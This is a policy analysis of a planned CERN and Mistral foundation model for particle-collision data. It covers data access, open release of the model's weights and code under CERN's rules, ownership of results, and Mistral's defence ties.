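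They trained several designs in the same way, including one transferred from proton collisions, to find out which improves fastest with more data, parameters and computing. They then tested the models on identifying particles, telling real jets from chance clusters of particles, and correcting the measured energy of jets. Gonçalves's conference abstract lists these tests without scores, so it shows that such a model is feasible but not how well it works.

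*Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026), published in Nature Machine Intelligence, describes EveNet, a model pretrained on 500 million simulated collisions. EveNet did better than earlier methods in searches for heavy particles and unusual Higgs decays, especially when there were few examples to learn from. Its developers then ran it on public CMS data and rediscovered the upsilon, a particle known since 1977. This is a modest test, but it shows that a model trained on simulation can find a real particle in recorded collisions.

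These models don't have to be large. *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 3 million parameters, pretrained on an LHC dataset. The pretrained model was more accurate than equivalent models trained from scratch when the labelled datasets were small.

### What is left of "the first foundation model"

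CERN's claim can hold only in a narrower sense, and the data behind earlier models help to show which.

*EveNet* already works on whole collisions, so the planned model would not be the first to do so. If the partners later added recorded collisions, it would not be the first to learn from those either. *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics* cites a workshop paper by Tanaka and others, from a 2023 conference, on pretraining with "real particle collision data".

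Earlier work has also started from detector signals. In *FM4NPP*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a foundation model for sPHENIX, an experiment at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. The model learns from spacepoints, the positions where charged particles leave signals in a tracking chamber. According to *Track finding and particle identification performance with particle physics foundation models* (2026), the model's developers designed it to support several reconstruction tasks. *SuperJEPA* (2026) mentions several models pretrained directly on low-level detector data and concludes that such training can transfer between tasks within one detector.

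FM4NPP uses only one part of one detector, at a different collider, so a single model for the whole reconstruction chain at the LHC could still be a first. But other groups are close, and one may build such a model before CERN and Mistral have trained anything. *OmniX* (2026), a November paper on a model for jets and whole collisions, cites an October paper with "an end-to-end model for future colliders" in its title.

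### How outsiders get unreleased data

An outsider who wants unreleased data has four possible routes, all of which go through the collaborations.

An institute gets the most complete access by joining an experiment. CMS had 246 member institutes and about 2,300 authors in late 2025, mostly from universities and public laboratories. Members get the data, but they also share the work of running the experiment and follow its rules on publication. This would be a large commitment for a company that wants to train one model.

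Individual researchers can sometimes get access without full membership. Under the 2020 policy, collaborations "may offer appropriate association programmes" for outside scientists, but are not required to. The CMS constitution lets researchers become affiliates, who can use the collaboration's data and resources without being full members. The CMS data policy mentions this scheme in a single sentence and does not specify whether a company's employees could qualify, who would approve them or whether they could copy data to their employer's computers. ATLAS, ALICE and LHCb set their own terms for association, so an arrangement with CMS would not carry over to them.

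An outsider can also ask an experiment to publish new data. ATLAS has made many such datasets for particular projects, and Marshall said it was "quite amenable" to making more if the request was well motivated. He thought machine learning was the best motivation. ATLAS has provided data for public competitions on identifying Higgs bosons and reconstructing tracks, and more recently simulated data for identifying the quarks behind jets. The disadvantage for a company is that everyone else gets the data too.

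The last route is a specific agreement between the company and a collaboration. The 2020 policy has no procedure for such an agreement, and CMS's data policy has no rule for giving data privately to a company. CMS requires its Collaboration Board to approve public releases, after a proposal from the experiment's Data Preservation Coordinator, so giving the same data to a company privately would presumably need at least as much approval.

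CERN's signature on a statement of intent does not replace any of these steps. Under the CMS rules, for instance, the Collaboration Board decides whether to release data.

### Three cases for Mistral

What Mistral could receive, and whether its competitors could get the same, depends mainly on which data the partners want.

| | 2020 policy | Who must agree | Could rivals get the same? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
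| Public data | permits it | nobody | yes |
| Unreleased simulation from an experiment | silent on private sharing | the experiment | only if the experiment publishes it or offers them a similar deal |
| Recent recorded data | not yet due for public release; silent on private sharing | the experiment | yes after an early public release; otherwise only with a similar deal |

**Mistral downloads public data.** Mistral could have done this before the partnership, and so could anyone else, including OpenAI and Google. The obstacles are practical. CMS's 4 petabytes would take about 37 days to download over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second line, and Marshall identified CERN's limited bandwidth as the main bottleneck for people using ATLAS's open data. He has suggested putting a second copy elsewhere, possibly on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets.

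Marshall also proposed testing foundation models entirely with public ATLAS data, by training them on the event generators' output and then fine-tuning them on the reconstructed collisions. A rival could already do this, but without detector signals, the resulting model would not cover the full reconstruction chain.

**Mistral receives unreleased simulation.** This case is closest to what CERN announced, assuming the simulated collisions come from an experiment. The policy covers simulation only as something to publish alongside recorded data. Neither the policy nor the CMS rules forbid sharing it sooner, and CMS and ATLAS have both published simulation before the matching recorded data. CMS released simulated 2018 collisions for machine-learning studies, although its recorded data from that year are not yet public. ATLAS's published generator output includes collisions at 13.6 TeV, the energy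 of Run 3, but ATLAS has released no recorded data from that run for research.

An experiment that wanted to help could publish the samples for everyone, and Mistral would have no advantage except its head start and its access to CERN's experts. If the experiment gave the samples only to Mistral, competitors would be at a real disadvantage, and the 2020 policy would not entitle them to the same files. The policy would not help them much with simulations of the HL-LHC either, because its timetable depends on the end of a run and the first HL-LHC run has not started.

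If CERN simulated an invented detector instead, it would need no experiment's permission to share the collisions with Mistral or publish them.

**Mistral receives recent recorded data.** Run 3 collision data would not normally be released to the public for years. CMS's Collaboration Board could release it early in exceptional circumstances, but competitors would then get it too. Giving the data to Mistral alone would require a separate arrangement, and the collaboration would have good reasons to hesitate. The delay exists partly so that the physicists who built and ran the detector can use its data first. An outside company with a copy could, in principle, find something before they did.

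The experiment could reduce that risk by limiting what Mistral may do with the data, or letting it work only on the collaboration's computers. CMS's affiliate scheme might be a starting point for individual researchers. A full copy of the raw data would be a much bigger exception, since it would give Mistral broader access than most of the experiment's own physicists have.

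## Whether the model, its code and its training data would be open

CERN and Mistral have not said whether they would release the Large Physics Model. They would have to decide separately for each part, since a developer can publish a model's weights without its training data, or the reverse.

### What there is to release

Anyone with the weights (the trained parameters), the code that prepares the input and enough computing power can run the model, test it on their own collision data and train it further. The weights are close to useless without that code, because a reconstruction model expects sensor signals in a particular order, with particular units and coordinates.

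The training code records the developers' choices, such as which collisions they left out and which errors they penalised most. A physicist can read it to look for mistakes or run it on other data, though most university groups could afford to run it only at a smaller scale.

If the simulated training data were published, other people could train rival models on it, look for faults such as repeated pile-up hits, and check that none of the test collisions had slipped into the training set and inflated the scores. But the size of the data would make it difficult to share. Two petabytes, a rough guess for two billion simulated events, would take about 18 days to download over a dedicated 10-gigabit line and would enlarge the CERN Open Data Portal by about 40%. The partners could instead publish a sample along with the simulation software and settings, and let others generate the rest, but detector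 simulation takes so much computing that few groups could do it.

Evaluation results would show how many real tracks the model finds, how many false ones it adds and how precisely it measures energy. If the partners published only the scores, outsiders would have to take the scores on trust. With the test collisions and the scoring code as well, another group could repeat the test or run it on its own model.

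Documentation is the easiest part to publish. It would describe the simulated detector, the kinds of collision in the simulation and the model's known weaknesses. A model trained without examples of a certain particle may label it as something else with high confidence, and a user who had only the weights would have no warning of this.

| Part | Checking a result | Retraining the model | Adapting it to another detector |
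| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | run the same model on the same input | not from scratch | yes, with some simulated collisions from the new detector |
| Training code | look for errors in the method | yes, with suitable data | yes, but from scratch and at full cost |
| Simulated training data | look for faults and leaked test collisions | yes, with the code or a substitute for it | only if the detectors are similar |
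| Evaluation results | compare scores, or repeat the test if the test data are public | gives a target to match | gives a baseline |
| Documentation | shows whether the model suited the task | helps, but leaves out details | shows which inputs have to change |

The weights make adaptation cheap, as CERN's shower model CaloDiT-2 suggests.

Checking a published measurement would remain difficult even if every part of the model were public. If ATLAS used the model to reconstruct the collisions behind a new result, an outside physicist would need the original detector signals to repeat that step, and the experiments keep those closed apart from small samples. The physicist could run the model on simulated collisions to confirm that it works as described, but couldn't confirm what it did with the real ones.

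### What CERN's rules ask for

Article II of CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, signed in 1953, requires that the results of CERN's "experimental and theoretical work shall be published or otherwise made generally available". CERN regards this requirement as the basis of its open science.

It is a binding duty, but it is unclear how it applies to a trained model, for three reasons:

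- The Convention covers "results". A model could be a result of research, or it could be an instrument for getting results, like a detector.
- CERN can meet the duty by publishing. A journal article that described the model and its performance might be enough, even if nobody outside could download the weights.
- The duty covers CERN's own work. If Mistral's staff trained the model on Mistral's computers, the company could argue that the weights were only partly CERN's.

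CERN also sees publication as compatible with owning technology. In the introduction to its intellectual property policy, CERN repeats the Convention's duty to publish, then notes that building and running accelerators generates intellectual property with other applications.

The 2022 Open Science Policy is more detailed. CERN (2023) records that the policy went to its directors for endorsement and then to its Council, where the member states sit, for acknowledgement. It came into force on 1 October 2022. Dallmeier-Tiessen (2023), in *CERN OS Policy*, listed the policy's nine domains: publications, research data, software, hardware, research integrity and reproducibility, infrastructure, research assessment, education and outreach, and citizen science. AI models are not among them, which is unsurprising because the policy took effect two months before ChatGPT launched. CERN planned to update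 the policy every two years, but its open science website gives October 2022 as the date of the last revision.

CERN's firmest requirement is that its authors publish all their peer-reviewed primary research articles open access, normally under a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with attribution. Everyone would therefore be able to read a research article by CERN physicists about the model, but the requirement does not cover the weights or oblige anyone to write such an article.

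For software, which includes training code, CERN states in the policy that it "contributes to open source software relevant to its mission", and it links to the list of licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. CERN's Open Source Programme Office, created in 2023, helps staff with open-source software and hardware and works with outside partners. According to CERN's 2025 report on knowledge transfer, the office is building a catalogue of software that outsiders could reuse, and the model's code would be an obvious candidate.

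Model weights are harder to classify as software or data. Physicists would load and run them like software, but they are a file of numbers calculated from data. CERN's general preference for openness would favour release in either case, but the choice of licence and of CERN hosting service would depend on the classification.

The implementation plan CERN published in 2023 was meant to record the "current as well as planned efforts" of the groups involved. CERN reports on progress every two years and monitors some of it continuously. CERN's *Open Science* page describes tracking of open-access papers, the volume of public data and the impact of open-source software, but not of AI models.

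The broadest wording comes from the office of the Chief Information Officer, which Porcari leads. CERN's *Open Science Policies* page describes the aim of making "publications, data, software, and other digital assets" accessible and reusable, and a trained model is surely a digital asset. But this wording is from a website introduction, which also says that CERN should implement openness "responsibly", and that leaves room for exceptions.

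### The AI strategy

CERN's AI strategy for 2026–2030 is the most recent of these documents and the only one written with AI in mind. In it, CERN promises to "favour" open science and the open-source release of software and datasets, as its existing policies do, "while protecting critical assets and data".

CERN never mentions model weights in the strategy, and its openness principle names software and datasets but not models. The omission is odd because CERN divides AI technology into five layers and says it will concentrate on three of them: applications, models and infrastructure. CERN may have thought of models as software, but someone who wanted to keep the weights private could point out that the principle does not name them.

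"Favour" expresses a preference, and the strategy makes an exception for "critical assets" without defining them or giving a test for identifying them. The exception could cover accelerator controls, security systems or unreleased collision data, which few people would want CERN to publish, but it could also cover a valuable trained model.

CERN wants scientists to use AI methods that are validated and "reproducible" and that meet its standards of openness and rigour. It does not specify whether "reproducible" means that another physicist can run the same model on the same input and get the same output or, in a stronger sense, that another group can train an equivalent model. The first requires only the weights and some code, while the second requires the training code and either the data or a full recipe for making them.

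CERN also intends to favour partnerships that bring returns to its member states and strengthen their competitiveness and technological sovereignty. This could become an argument against a full release, because American and Chinese companies could use the model as freely as European ones. But European universities and companies would also get the model for free, without having to depend on Mistral for it. The strategy does not rank sovereignty against openness, so CERN's management would have to settle any conflict between them.

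The rules generally favour openness, most clearly for papers, code and datasets, but none clearly requires the release of a model's weights.

### "Serve the whole physics community and be shared"

Porcari's statement in CERN's October release goes further than the strategy in one respect, because "whole" includes theorists, physicists at other colliders and people at universities that belong to no LHC experiment. A model available only inside CERN would not fit that statement.

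She did not say who would do the sharing. CERN could publish the model under its policies, or Mistral could publish it under one of its licences. If the training data came from an experiment collaboration, that collaboration would also have a say over the data.

It is also unclear who would receive the model. Porcari said the capabilities could serve physicists, but did not specify whether the partners would share them only with physicists, with everyone or only with each other. If only physicists could receive the model, someone would have to decide who counts as a physicist, and the licence would have to prohibit them from passing it on. Such a licence would not be open source, because the Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that restrict who may use the software or for what purpose. The experiments' CC0 data releases have no such restrictions.

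Porcari also did not name a licence. The nearest thing to a hint is the company profile at the end of the release, which describes Mistral as a lab that builds "state-of-the-art open-weight models, products and infrastructure". This is a standard description of the whole company, which mentions products alongside open weights and doesn't commit Mistral to anything for this model.

### How Mistral licenses its models

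Mistral's record suggests that it would be willing to release the weights, though sometimes with conditions. It released all four models in the Mistral 3 family at launch, including the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the legal notices. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* lists the same licence for Mistral Small 4, a smaller model from 2026.

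Mistral has long released some other models on tighter terms. An older version of its *Model weights* page listed Mistral 7B and several others under Apache 2.0, but it listed the earlier Mistral Large under a research licence and Codestral, a model for programming, under a "non-production" licence. People could download the last two, but companies had to buy a separate licence to use them commercially.

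The licence for Mistral Large 4 is the most relevant recent example, because Mistral published it two weeks after signing with CERN. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive open-source licence. Mistral's version allows people to use, change, further train and redistribute the model, including commercially. Anyone who passes the weights on only has to include the licence notice.

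The exception is that a company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4 if it or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business. Mistral defines such a service as one where outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Products with the model built into specific functions do not count, and neither does merely forwarding requests to a model that someone else runs. The exception has no revenue threshold, so it applies to small hosting companies too. Cornelißen noted that the licence doesn't specify how much freedom a product's customers can have before the product counts as a service.

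If the partners chose the same licence for the Large Physics Model, the exception would barely affect most physicists. A university could download the model, adapt it to its own detector and share the new version. CERN could probably also offer it to physicists as a free online service. This would resemble the definition because users would control the inputs, but CERN would not be running it as a business. A cloud company would need Mistral's permission to sell hosted access to physics departments, which could matter to those without suitable computers.

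How much openness mattered would depend on the model's size, because larger models need more hardware to run. The standard version of Mistral's Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's high-end B300 processors. A compressed version runs on four B200 or B300 processors, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing collider models are far smaller, some with only a few million parameters, and CERN has not said how big this one would be.

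Even releasing a model's weights under Apache 2.0 does not make the whole project open. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares the openness of AI models, has separate criteria for documentation, data descriptions and licences. To meet its licence criterion in full, a developer must use approved open-source licences for everything, including "all data sources and training pipeline code". Cornelißen's account of the Large 4 release covers the weights, a compressed version and a forthcoming technical report, but not training data or code.

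### Mistral's physics models

Mistral's language models may be a poor guide to what it would do with a physics model, because its physics work has different customers and a different history. Most of that work comes from Emmi AI, which Mistral bought in May 2026.

Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists seven papers behind this work. Five have links to GitHub, where readers can look for published code. These five include AB-UPT, which predicts the flow of air around cars and aircraft, and GyroSwin, which simulates turbulence in the plasma of a fusion reactor. The list doesn't give the licences or show whether trained weights are included.

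All seven papers appeared before Mistral bought Emmi, the latest in December 2025. They are evidence that Emmi's researchers were willing to share their work, but they do not show what Mistral will do with physics models.

Mistral's own first move was to launch a commercial product, Mistral for Industrial Engineering, within weeks of buying Emmi. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* named Airbus, BMW, EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM as the first customers. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* describes the product as combining Mistral's language models with Emmi's physics simulation. Mistral's work for BMW includes models for crash simulation, so the crash model it introduced in December 2026 probably belongs to this commercial line.

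Mistral has published research behind its physics models and sells a product based on it. It could treat the Large Physics Model the same way, with a public paper and some public code but a private model. But a collider model has few paying customers, so Mistral would lose little direct revenue by giving the weights away and would gain some prestige. It would have more reason to protect the training methods if they also worked for cars and aircraft.

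### Full release

In the most open outcome, the partners would publish the weights, training code, simulated data, evaluation results and documentation under standard open licences. This would satisfy the Convention on any reading, as well as the AI strategy's preference for open software and datasets and its demand for reproducible methods in the stronger sense. Another laboratory could check the whole process, retrain the model with a different simulation or take over maintenance if Mistral stopped supporting it. Continued maintenance matters because collider programmes last for decades and few AI companies are even ten years old.

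The obstacles would come from the code and the data. If Mistral used the same training software for its industrial customers, publishing it would help competitors. CERN could avoid this by releasing a simpler version that trained the same model more slowly. If the collisions came from an experiment's official simulation, that experiment would have to agree to publish them. Simulating an invented detector would remove the need for this agreement, but the model would need more adaptation before any LHC experiment could use it.

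Preparing a release also takes work. ATLAS already says it lacks the people to publish more of its data, and a model with new versions every year would need someone to document each one.

### Open weights alone

The partners could publish the weights, the code needed to run them and a scientific paper, but keep the training code and data private. This would most closely match Mistral's usual practice, and is probably the most likely outcome if the project succeeds.

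It would give outside physicists most of what they want for daily use. They could run the model, measure its errors and adapt it to another detector. They could also keep a fixed copy, which matters because an analysis can take years and changing the model partway through would alter the results. They could not find out whether a strange error came from the simulation or the training method, or rebuild the model without the error. They would also have little part in the model's design. *Large Physics Models* had proposed that physicists build and refine such models together, in an organisation patterned on the experiments.

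Publishing the weights and a paper would very likely satisfy the Convention. Under Apache 2.0, the weights would be "generally available" in any ordinary sense. Under the Large 4 licence, they would still be available to nearly everyone, but the licence would not count as open source because of its exception for hosting companies.

This outcome would fit CERN's AI strategy poorly. The strategy's openness principle covers software and datasets, but the partners would withhold most of the software and the whole dataset while releasing the model, which the principle does not mention. CERN could justify this by treating the code and data as critical assets, but that would be hard to argue for data on collisions simulated in an invented detector.

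### Access for CERN and its partners only

The partners could also restrict the model to themselves and the experiments that work with them. If all four collaborations had access, most physicists who reconstruct LHC collisions could use the model, but theorists, physicists at other colliders and outside users of open data could not.

CERN could probably defend this under the letter of its rules. It would publish a paper to meet the Convention's duty and argue that the model was a tool. The experiments set a precedent by publishing their measurements but almost never their analysis code. The word "favour" and the exception for critical assets in the AI strategy would also help CERN's case.

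The outcome would fit badly with the purpose of those rules, and worse with Porcari's statement. A physicist outside the partnership could read that the model had improved a measurement but could not test the model, even on simulated collisions. Only people who already had access could reproduce the result. The experiments could still check one another's use of the model, which is more scrutiny than most private models get, but they would all rely on the same weights.

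An online service would be a partial remedy. If CERN or Mistral let any physicist submit simulated collisions and receive the reconstructed particles, the model could "serve the whole physics community" without being released. Outsiders could measure its performance, but they couldn't examine its internal workings, and they could adapt it only as far as the operator allowed. After an update, they could repeat their earlier tests only if the operator kept the old version running.

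The partners could also release each version of the model after a delay of about five years, as the experiments do with their collision data. Physicists could then check older results. But AI models become outdated much faster than collision data, so after five years the public version might be useful mainly as a record.

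## Who may own the results and sell products built on them

Somebody will own the model even if the partners release it, and the methods they develop while training it could be worth more to Mistral than the model itself. CERN gave no terms for ownership or revenue in its October announcement. Until there is a contract, the best guide is CERN's general rules for working with industry, especially its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020, CERN/FC/6391).

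CERN's managers presented this policy, an update of one from 2010, to the Finance Committee, where member states sit, in March 2020, for information rather than a vote. CERN still listed it on its document server in June 2026, and it does not seem to have been replaced. But on 29 June 2026 CERN published a separate procedure for research and development (R&D) agreements, with its own clause on intellectual property, so the partnership could fall under either the policy or the procedure.

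### Which rules apply

The 2020 policy applies when CERN deliberately passes on its knowledge or technology, or uses it to create something new, for research outside particle physics or for commercial use. A model that only reconstructs LHC collisions for physicists serves neither purpose, so most of the policy might not apply to it.

The project may well go further than that, since CERN wrote that it could later serve other sciences and Mistral sells physics models to industry. CERN also defines collaborative R&D broadly. The partners must agree on goals and each contribute technology or resources, and the results must have "potential for commercial exploitation", but nobody has to be planning a product. CERN's *Intellectual Property Management*, a web page for prospective partners, lists computing among the fields open to such projects.

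Part of the policy also applies to technology that CERN develops purely for its own research. CERN normally keeps ownership of this technology and always makes sure that its scientific programme can use it freely.

The June procedure may suit the first stage of the project better. CERN wrote it for R&D in which both sides contribute staff and materials and share the risk of failure, and it doesn't require a commercial aim. In *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026), Pierini, now CERN's AI lead, called the project "high-risk, high-gain" and said it would need a big investment and might not work.

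Mistral's eligibility is doubtful, though. The procedure is for "institutions", which CERN's *Potential Future Research and Development Collaborations* defines as scientific institutes, universities, funding agencies, public bodies "and similar entities". A company with private investors is not obviously similar. Institutions must also match CERN's contribution in staff and money, and CERN advertises the opportunities in advance. The October release mentions neither a matching contribution nor an earlier call for partners.

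| | 2020 policy | June 2026 procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | use outside particle physics, or commercial use | R&D that CERN needs, with shared costs and risks |
| Partners | companies and research institutes | "institutions"; companies not mentioned |
| Owner of the results | whoever generated them; joint ownership possible | left to each agreement |
| CERN's rights if it is not the owner | free access for its scientific programme | a free, permanent, worldwide licence for its scientific programme |
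| Revenue from products | the partners must agree on a division | not mentioned |
| Approval | CERN's managers | Finance Committee, if CERN contributes over 200,000 Swiss francs |

CERN and Mistral could also negotiate their own terms. Murphy (2015) reported in *CERN Open Innovation Project Steps Up Collaboration* that CERN openlab, a programme for joint work with technology companies, used a general framework agreement followed by project agreements and settled intellectual property clauses case by case. CERN's *OQI Framework Agreement*, for its Open Quantum Institute, has the same two-level structure. If CERN and Mistral did the same, their first binding contract might not settle who owns a particular result.

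### How the partners would divide the results

If the 2020 policy governs the project, each partner would have to list at the outset the technology it already has that the work or later products will require, along with any limits on its use. CERN might list its simulation software, and Mistral might list its training software and the model designs it acquired when it bought Emmi. Neither could simply list an experiment's simulated collisions, because the experiment's collaboration decides whether to share them.

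If the list were vague, the partners might later disagree about which parts of the work were new, for example if Mistral improved a training program it already owned. Some of the starting material would belong to neither partner. According to Duncombe, the first phase would produce a model of jets, and other physicists have already published several of those. Only the second phase would extend the model to whole collisions.

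CERN calls whatever the project produces "technological results", which should belong to the partner that generated them. The definition covers know-how, software, designs and processes, so a training method would count. It does not mention trained weights or datasets, so a carefully drafted contract would list them.

It is hard to say who "generated" a trained model. CERN's physicists might choose the collisions and decide what the model should learn, while Mistral's engineers might design the network and run the training. CERN may consider joint ownership in such cases. The owners would then sign a separate agreement on how to protect, use and sell the technology and how to split the revenue.

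The planned scale could strengthen Mistral's claim. Pierini told Duncombe that the model, which she calls FLARE, should be about as complex as OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The largest jet models in Moneta's April lecture had 3 billion. A larger model makes the project depend more on Mistral's experience with large training runs.

Universities might own a share too, because they employ many of the physicists who know the detectors best. Under CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017), CERN owns what its staff and associated researchers create unless an agreement, such as one with a researcher's home institute, provides otherwise.

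CERN could use the results free of charge for its scientific programme, whoever owned them. It could also use a partner's pre-existing technology where the results depend on it, such as Mistral's private software if the model ran only on that. These rights would not automatically extend to physicists at other colliders. The June procedure is more explicit about sharing, since it lets CERN license the results to partners and contractors it chooses, but only for CERN's programme.

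CERN would also keep the right to exploit the results in fields that don't interest its partner. For instance, if Mistral were interested in using a method only in engineering, CERN could license it to a maker of medical scanners.

The policy requires a clear arrangement for sharing revenue but sets no percentages. CERN keeps its share in-house. A third goes to the team that developed the technology, up to 100,000 francs a year, and a third to the team's department, up to 200,000. The rest goes to a fund for further knowledge transfer. If CERN earned 1.2 million francs from one technology in a year, the fund would receive 900,000, and the member states would get no direct payment.

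### Exclusive licences, software and approval

An exclusive licence would let Mistral use a CERN technology commercially while its competitors could not. CERN considers granting one when bringing the technology to market takes a large investment, which exclusivity would protect, or when the industrial partner has paid for the whole research project. Pierini's remark that "we will have a big investment to make" suggests that CERN expects to pay for at least part of this project, so Mistral would probably have to rely on the first condition.

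Exclusivity would depend on Mistral selling something, and CERN's scientists could still use the technology freely. But these limits apply only to technology that CERN owns at least in part. Mistral would need no licence for results it owned outright, and could refuse to share them with competitors.

CERN favours open source for any software it owns, even partly, but allows exceptions. Its 2017 software policy gives reasons for choosing either an open-source or a proprietary licence, and several apply to this project. CERN recommends open source when the main users are academic or when the work depends on checks by a wider community. It recommends a proprietary licence when a commercial partner wants the software for a specialised field. All owners must approve the licence for software written with outside contributors.

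Agreements under the 2020 policy are approved largely within CERN. Section and group leaders must approve each one, and the department head and a director must also approve any that takes more than 20 days of staff time. The Director-General settles disputes about what the policy means. The Finance Committee receives an annual count of contracts by type and partner, which would not include the terms Mistral had agreed to.

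### The general principles

CERN applies ten general principles to all its knowledge transfer. The first is to spread technology as widely as possible, and to put this before revenue when the two conflict. CERN defines "dissemination" to include commercial exploitation as well as publication, so a closed product that many manufacturers used would count as dissemination.

CERN also promises equal opportunities for industry in all its member states, for example by promoting available technologies widely, and it prefers companies established in those states. Mistral meets this preference because France is a member state, as are Austria and Germany, where much of the Emmi team works. It is harder to judge whether the partnership gives other companies an equal opportunity. Pierini told Duncombe that Mistral was "the only company at this level that you have in Europe". That could justify choosing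 Mistral to train the model, but it would not justify denying other European companies the resulting methods.

Another principle is fair competition when CERN later buys something. After years of joint work, Mistral would know CERN's needs better than any rival bidder for, say, a contract to host the model. CERN would have to take measures against that advantage. CERN needs its Finance Committee's approval to buy anything worth more than 200,000 francs without competition, according to its *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*.

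The plainest principle, "No knowledge transfer for military applications", is also the hardest to reconcile with Mistral's business. It is based on the founding Convention, under which CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".

### Mistral's physics and defence business

Brandstetter, the Emmi co-founder who represents Mistral publicly on the CERN project, also leads the company's work for industrial customers. Emmi AI (2026) announced on 19 May that its team of more than 30 researchers and engineers would join Mistral, and that Mistral would open an office in Linz, Emmi's home city. Mistral (2026) gave mainly industrial reasons for buying Emmi, but also said the purchase would advance "our understanding of fundamental physics".

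When Mistral introduced its physics products in May, it wrote that "the same model class", retrained on the relevant physics, transfers between aerospace, cars, electronics, energy and industrial equipment, but it did not list particle physics (Mistral, 2026).

The crash model Mistral announced in December gives some idea of what might transfer. Mistral trained it on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Adapting it to a finer simulation than any in its training data took one-eighteenth as much data as training a model from scratch. The parallel with a collider model is limited, though, because the crash model predicts how a known structure will deform, while reconstruction has to identify unknown particles from noisy signals. General techniques for training large models efficiently seem more likely to transfer than anything specific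 to collisions.

Mistral plans to release the crash model's weights in January 2027 and to help companies adapt the model to their own vehicles through Forge, one of its commercial products. It could do the same with a collider model, giving away the weights and charging for the expertise behind them. Mistral says ten large industrial companies chose it as an engineering partner in 2026, but The Next Web noted at the May product launch that it had disclosed no contract values. Mistral also has investors to repay. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) reported that the company had raised about €3.7 billion and was aiming for a stock-market listing.

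Some of Mistral's customers work in defence. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with Airbus that will cover commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space, from early design to onboard systems. In November the two companies extended it to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Mistral's introduction to its physics products lists "defense readiness" first among engineering needs.

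Mistral also works directly for the military. Thierry (2026) reported in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that the French armed forces ministry uses Mistral's AI to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotics unit called Pendragon. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) named Mistral, Thales and Safran among the companies involved in Arcadia, a French command-and-control programme that had failed to win European funding. Mistral also has an alliance with Helsing, a German defence company.

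None of these reports links the defence work to CERN. But a method that Mistral learned from collision data could easily reach a customer that does military work.

### An example: from collisions to aircraft

Suppose that, while working on the Large Physics Model, the partners find a way to train a network on millions of irregularly spaced points with less computing. Detector hits are such points, and so are the points where an engineer calculates the air pressure around a wing. Mistral then uses the method to train an airflow model for a company that builds both airliners and military aircraft. The customer supplies the training data, so the product contains no collision data, and it includes no part of the original model.

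The 2020 policy would settle some of the resulting questions but leave many to the contract:

| Rule | Effect in this case | What only a contract can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-existing technology | Mistral keeps the training software it started with | whether the method is a new result or an improvement to that software |
| Ownership | Mistral's, if its engineers devised the method alone; possibly joint, if CERN's staff helped | how much help makes CERN a joint owner |
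| CERN's access | free use for its scientific programme | whether the experiments' member institutes can use it too |
| Revenue | the partners must agree on a division | CERN's percentage, and how much of the product's price is due to the method |
| Other fields | CERN may exploit the method where Mistral has no interest | which fields Mistral claims |
| Equal opportunities | CERN should offer technology that it owns to other companies in its member states | whether Mistral's rivals can license a jointly owned method |
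| Military use | CERN may not transfer technology for it | whether the ban reaches Mistral's own results and its customers |
| Liability | CERN normally gives no guarantee | who pays if a fault in the method leads to a bad design |

If CERN's staff devised the method, Mistral would need a licence, and CERN would have to include a ban on military use. If Mistral's engineers devised it alone, they would own it, and the policy does not settle whether CERN would have transferred anything. Mistral could argue that CERN had not, while CERN could reply that its physicists, its simulations and the problem it supplied had made the discovery possible.

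Even an agreed ban on military use could mean several things. It might bar Mistral from supplying any customer that has a defence division, which would rule out Airbus and much of the European aerospace industry. It might instead allow such a customer to use the product for airliners but not for fighters. The same engineers may work on both, and a better way to calculate the airflow over a wing is useful for either, so the customer would need separate installations or usage records, and someone would have to check them. The weakest version would stop only CERN's own staff from helping with military work and would not restrict Mistral.

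CERN would also struggle to notice a breach, because a finished airflow model does not show how its developers trained it. CERN would need a right to inspect Mistral's code or question its engineers. Legal protection for the method itself is limited. Copyright covers the code but not the idea behind it, and in the *ARIES AMICI workshop presentation*, CERN's knowledge transfer staff advise against patenting software. CERN would therefore have to rely on confidentiality, which is hard to enforce against engineers who remember what worked.

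If the partners published the method, CERN would lose even the power to object, and Mistral or any other company could use it for the military aircraft without asking. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that a contract can prohibit military use but "a mere publication" cannot. CERN also acknowledges in its 2017 software policy that it cannot enforce its non-military clause under an open-source licence.

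### Return to member states or private gain

Supporters of industrial reuse say the member states asked for it. CERN records in the 2020 policy that these states wanted their industries, and research institutes outside particle physics, to benefit from its technology. In its AI strategy, CERN promises to turn AI developed for particle physics into industrial applications and produce a measurable return on public investment. Hartley, writing for CERN about its purchasing rules, noted that a higher return to member states was already a main objective for 2021–2025.

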